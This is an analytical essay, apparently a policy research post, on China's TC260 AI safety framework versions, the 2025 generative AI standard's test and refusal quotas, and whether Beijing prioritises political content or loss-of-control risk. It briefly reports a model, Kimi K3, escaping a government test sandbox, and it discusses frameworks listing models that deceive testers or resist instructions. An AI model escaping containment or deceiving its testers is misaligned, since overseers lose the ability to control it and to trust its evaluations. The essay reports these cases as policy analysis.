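Content risk clearly remained in version 2.0, where Sheehan and Singer see the Party's "unwavering focus" on "information content risks". Jiang describes remedies including labelling and tracing AI-generated content, and using deepfake detection tools when governments publish information or courts collect evidence. Harmful content and cognitive confrontation probably stayed among the application risks, since SESEC reports that version 2.0 kept the overall structure of version 1.0, and Wang contrasts the new section with them.

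It is harder to tell whether version 2.0 kept the phrase "ideological security". Sheehan and Singer, SESEC and Jiang don't mention it in their accounts of that version, but they wrote mostly about what had changed and could easily have passed over a phrase that had stayed the same.

In version 3.0, the preface, the principles, the inherent risks and the entries on agents and embodied AI do not mention ideology or cognitive warfare. This is weak evidence that TC260 dropped them, because version 1.0 listed both under application risks, and that part of version 3.0 continues for several pages after the entries on agents and robots. CCTV mentions "content recognition" and traceability among the remedies, so TC260 was still interested in content. "Content recognition" is broad enough to include detecting both deepfakes and forbidden opinions.

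Loss of control has therefore become more prominent since 2024, but there is no good evidence that this came at the expense of content control. In the table, "not established" means that the published summaries and commentaries do not settle where a risk is placed. It does not mean that the risk is absent.

| Risk | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or illegal content | Application risk, cyberspace group; also under training data | Present; probably an application risk | Illegal output under inherent model and data risks; any separate content entry not established |
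| Ideological security | Named once, in the content entry | Not established | Not in the preface, principles or inherent risks; otherwise not established |
| Cognitive warfare | Application risk, cognitive group | Probably an application risk | Not established |
| Weapons misuse | Application risk, real-world group | Real-world threat, with a fuller explanation | Not established |
| Models that deceive testers or resist instructions | No separate entry | Not established | Inherent risk, model group |
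| AI escaping human control | Application risk, ethics group | Derivative risk; also a principle and an appendix | Derivative risk; also a principle |
| Disruption of the social order | Application risk, ethics group | Derivative risk | Effects on social structure and culture under derivative risks |

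## What gets enforced, and how outside analysts read the mix

Because the framework isn't binding, TC260 can add a risk to its list without requiring companies to do anything about it. The tests a company must run before launching a chatbot are a better guide to official priorities.

### The 2025 standard for generative AI services

TC260 also administers GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. It was issued in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The roughly forty organisations that drafted the standard include Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry, but no propaganda body.

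The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so the standard is not itself a law. Its force comes from the filing process it was written to support, in which public AI services must register under the 2023 rules. A company whose model failed the tests would presumably have trouble registering. In its introduction, CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

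An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. Violations of "socialist core values" come first, starting with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. This group also includes harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. The order alone is weak evidence of the drafters' priorities, but they also set minimum amounts of test material for each risk.

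| Group of risks | Number of risks | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk | Questions to refuse, per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | None set | 20 | None set |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | None set | 20 | None set |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services | 2 | None set | 20 | None set |

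These requirements come close to ranking the risks, which the framework itself does not do. The core-values group gets twice as many keywords per risk as the discrimination group, and both get more test questions than any other group. In total, a company needs at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and 2,000 test questions, updated monthly.

To pass, a model must answer at least 1,000 of those questions, and 90% of its answers must be free of all 31 risks. It must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse. A company may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of the source's content is "illegal and unhealthy".

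A third test limits refusals to 5% of a set of legitimate questions, which must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". A company therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about China. The chatbot has to discuss these subjects while staying within the rules. The drafters also want answers to conform to common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception".

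If a company used the minimum number of questions, those on separatism would make up about 2.5% of the main test and 4% of the refusal test. A model could then get all of them wrong and still reach both pass marks, provided it did well on everything else. Regulators may be stricter in practice.

Neither the requirements nor the risk list has an entry for loss of control or CBRN weapons. A request for a nerve agent recipe might count as terrorism or as "other content prohibited by laws", but the standard sets no minimum number of test questions about weapons. It requires backdoor checks and emergency measures for models, but not tests of whether a model deceives its testers or resists being shut down.

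This is weaker evidence of official indifference than it seems. The standard mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and rules for such services will naturally be mostly about content. It also grew out of a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024, seven months before version 1.0 of the framework, so it was not an attempt to turn the framework into rules.

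The early start explains only part of the omission, though. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk given shortly after version 1.0 came out, a speaker noted that the May 2024 draft of the standard did not specify long-term risks, and thought it remained to be seen whether the framework's concerns would reach the final standards. The drafters did not add them to this one in the seven months that followed.

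### The standards plan and what followed

In January 2025 TC260 released a draft plan of 24 current and future standards for putting version 1.0 into practice. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that the plan included new standards on loss of control, alignment and the safety of agents. The plan also proposed a guide to building "guardrails" against loss of control, but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing it. According to Sheehan and Singer, some of the planned standards had taken effect by October 2025, and the ones they mention cover labelling AI-generated content.

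Later documents are mixed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out that TC260's September 2025 guidelines on responding to AI emergencies do not explicitly address frontier risks. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led safety test for models that addresses concerns such as data leaks and made-up answers.

The closest thing to a rule on loss of control is a set of joint guidelines on agents that the CAC and other bodies issued in May 2026. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep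 the final say over an agent's decisions. The word "operational" suggests that the drafters were thinking more of malfunctions than of an AI seeking power, but an agent that ignored a stop command would be a problem under either meaning. Reuters describes general duties and no test comparable to the 95% refusal test for chatbots.

### Political content first

Sheehan and Singer write that China has so far made binding AI rules mainly to control political content. Privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs have been secondary concerns, and they don't expect that order of priorities to change. The 2025 standard closely matches their account, including in the number of keywords.

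In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI risk in a journal affiliated with the CAC. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), a newsletter from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, describes the essay's six categories of risk. Chen began with political security. He warned that hostile forces could use fake audio, fake video and automated accounts for "public-opinion warfare", and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. His remedies included stronger Party leadership and tighter governance of online information.

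Lee argues that Americans debate safety against speed, while the Chinese debate is mostly about control against speed. The state security ministry and the CAC favor control. The economic planning and industry ministries, which must raise the use of AI agents and similar technology to more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, favor speed. People who work on frontier risks, such as those at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, have far less institutional power than either side. Lee adds that Chinese developers usually worry more about breaking content rules, which can endanger their business, than about what their models might be able to do in the future.

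This is good evidence about enforcement, but enforcement depends on what regulators know how to measure. The CAC could easily ask companies to prepare questions about separatism, but had no comparable test for whether a model would try to escape. The rules would have been lopsided even if officials had feared both dangers equally. Chen Yixin's essay has a similar weakness as evidence, since political security is his ministry's job.

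The excuse is becoming less convincing, however. Reuters reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the British AI Security Institute's sandbox (a closed test environment) in August 2026. Testers can now observe at least some of this behaviour, so regulators could begin to require tests for it.

### Real concern about catastrophe

Sheehan and Singer are also among those who take the catastrophic risks seriously. They see the additions to version 2.0 as "an attempt to proactively consider potential emerging large-scale risks", and suggest that Beijing may be starting to give weight to safety language that had been mostly symbolic. Their positions are compatible, because officials can address a new concern while giving the old one the same priority.

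Concordia AI has followed the same trend into 2026. It ran a brief on the regulator flagging loss-of-control and AI-related biological risks on 10 September, four days before version 3.0 came out. The regulator was evidently addressing these risks outside the yearly framework too. Concordia AI's newsletter had earlier noted that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies, which have little to do with propaganda work.

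The most striking evidence is an essay by Qing Yuan (2026) on the challenges of governing AI globally, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, which the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published in November 2026. One paragraph moves from deepfakes and "cognitive manipulation" to attacks on water and power systems and to autonomous weapons. The essay then says it is even more alarming that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival.

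That wording ranks loss of control above fake videos of politicians, which a Party journal that cared only about content would be unlikely to do. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. In the same post, jacquesthibs cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers take "explosion" more loosely to mean a burst. The journal's editors clearly didn't consider the passage a mistake, since the *Qiushi* website ran it again eleven days later.

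The essay's remedies are much milder than its warning. In a second extract on the *Qiushi* website, the author asks for safety red lines and for AI to remain under human control, but also for room to experiment. The author wants international cooperation to begin with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, which would postpone cooperation on the danger the essay treats as most alarming.

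Sceptics can also point out that Beijing refuses to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed coordinated efforts to slow frontier development. On 14 September, the day TC260 released version 3.0, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance (Lim, 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). Chinese state media called the idea a "Cold War playbook", according to Lee.

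The refusal doesn't prove much about China's sincerity. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown too, and a government that feared runaway AI could still be suspicious of a pause proposed by a leading company in a rival country. The shortage of binding tests is a better reason for doubt. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* gives what is probably the fairest description, which is that Chinese leaders have moved AI safety much higher on the agenda but "haven't made up their mind on what they think of it".

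### One concern about control

Sheehan and Singer remark that AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control. This suggests that the framework's ideological and safety concerns may be a single fear of losing control. Lee similarly notes that Xi Jinping's call for "human control" over AI raises the question "whose control?"

Official classifications give this some support. Concordia AI reports that a Politburo study session in February 2025 placed AI risks under "public security", in the same class as natural disasters, food safety and cybersecurity. Concordia AI also describes an essay from a national security research centre set up with the Central Propaganda Department's approval. The essay lists many AI dangers, including deepfakes, cyberattacks, social disruption and China falling behind other countries. It recommends preventing the use of AI for CBRN weapons but doesn't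 explicitly discuss loss of control.

The centre is a rare documented link between the Department and Chinese writing on AI safety. The link is weak because approving a research centre does not imply approving its essays, and the essay was not part of TC260's work.

Open models are the main difficulty for the view that loss of control is the one underlying fear. Once a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download and modify it, and neither the company nor the Party can take it back. Officials with that fear should be especially wary of such releases, but Sheehan and Singer describe the government as generally supportive of them. Version 2.0 warned that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones, but proposed little more than stronger assessment of flaws that spread from one model to others.

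Economic benefits may outweigh the fear, but that reply shows how flexible the explanation is. It explains well why one committee would list such different risks together, but poorly why some have pass marks and others get a paragraph of advice. "Human control" also doesn't always mean state control in the documents, since the 2026 guidelines on agents give users the final decision.

### A text for foreign readers

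The framework might also be partly diplomatic, meant to present China as a responsible AI power. Sheehan and Singer consider this possibility and find some support for it. In version 2.0, TC260 wrote that it had created version 1.0 to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative and to promote consensus among governments. The official English editions serve foreign readers. The English edition of version 1.0 was also firmer than the Chinese about uncontrollable AI, although loose translation could explain the difference.

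They still conclude that the main audience is domestic, and they seem to be right. TC260 released version 2.0 at China Cybersecurity Week, a week before the UN General Assembly meetings where China presented a different AI initiative. A government trying mainly to impress foreigners would have chosen the UN. The framework has also led to domestic standards, which a document written for diplomacy wouldn't need to do. A translation takes little effort and shows only that TC260 wanted foreigners to be able to read the text.

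TC260 probably released version 3.0 in September more because of the annual campaign than because of the summit between Xi and Trump, which took place in Washington later that month. It had released the earlier versions in September too. Concordia AI's brief on version 3.0 did connect the framework to the summit in its title, "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump".

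According to Lee, the White House announced that the summit had produced a US-China dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. The framework could help China in such talks by giving it a published position on loss of control that doesn't commit it to slowing down, though that may not be why China wrote it.

Past talks give some grounds for suspicion. An expert quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) said that Beijing had used AI safety meetings under the Biden administration mainly to gather information about the United States, often sending foreign ministry officials without technical knowledge of AI.

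### What would tell the readings apart

If TC260's next revision of the chatbot standard gave weapons knowledge or resistance to shutdown its own test questions and pass mark, it would be hard to maintain that only political content matters in practice. The same would be true if regulators required frontier models to meet a separate standard before release. If work on the 24 planned standards keeps yielding rules on labelling while the guardrails guide never appears, the case that regulators put content first gets stronger.

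How regulators treat a politically obedient but dangerous model would be even better evidence of their priorities. Kimi K3 is the sort of case to watch. If the CAC held back a model because it had escaped a sandbox, without objecting to its opinions, that would be convincing evidence of concern about catastrophe because the decision would be expensive for a Chinese company. Inspections of models that companies use only internally would be similarly good evidence, because a model with no public users can't affect public opinion much.

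The rules for the state's own AI systems would help show whether "human control" means the Party's control. If the police and the military had to meet the same requirements as private companies for stopping an AI agent, the phrase would mean more than obedience to the authorities. Exemptions would suggest that it means the Party's control, though secrecy may make them hard to see.

The expert quoted by Axios suggested watching whether China sends technical experts to the talks. Another sign would be whether China keeps working on loss-of-control standards at home if the talks collapse, since that work could hardly be meant to impress Washington.
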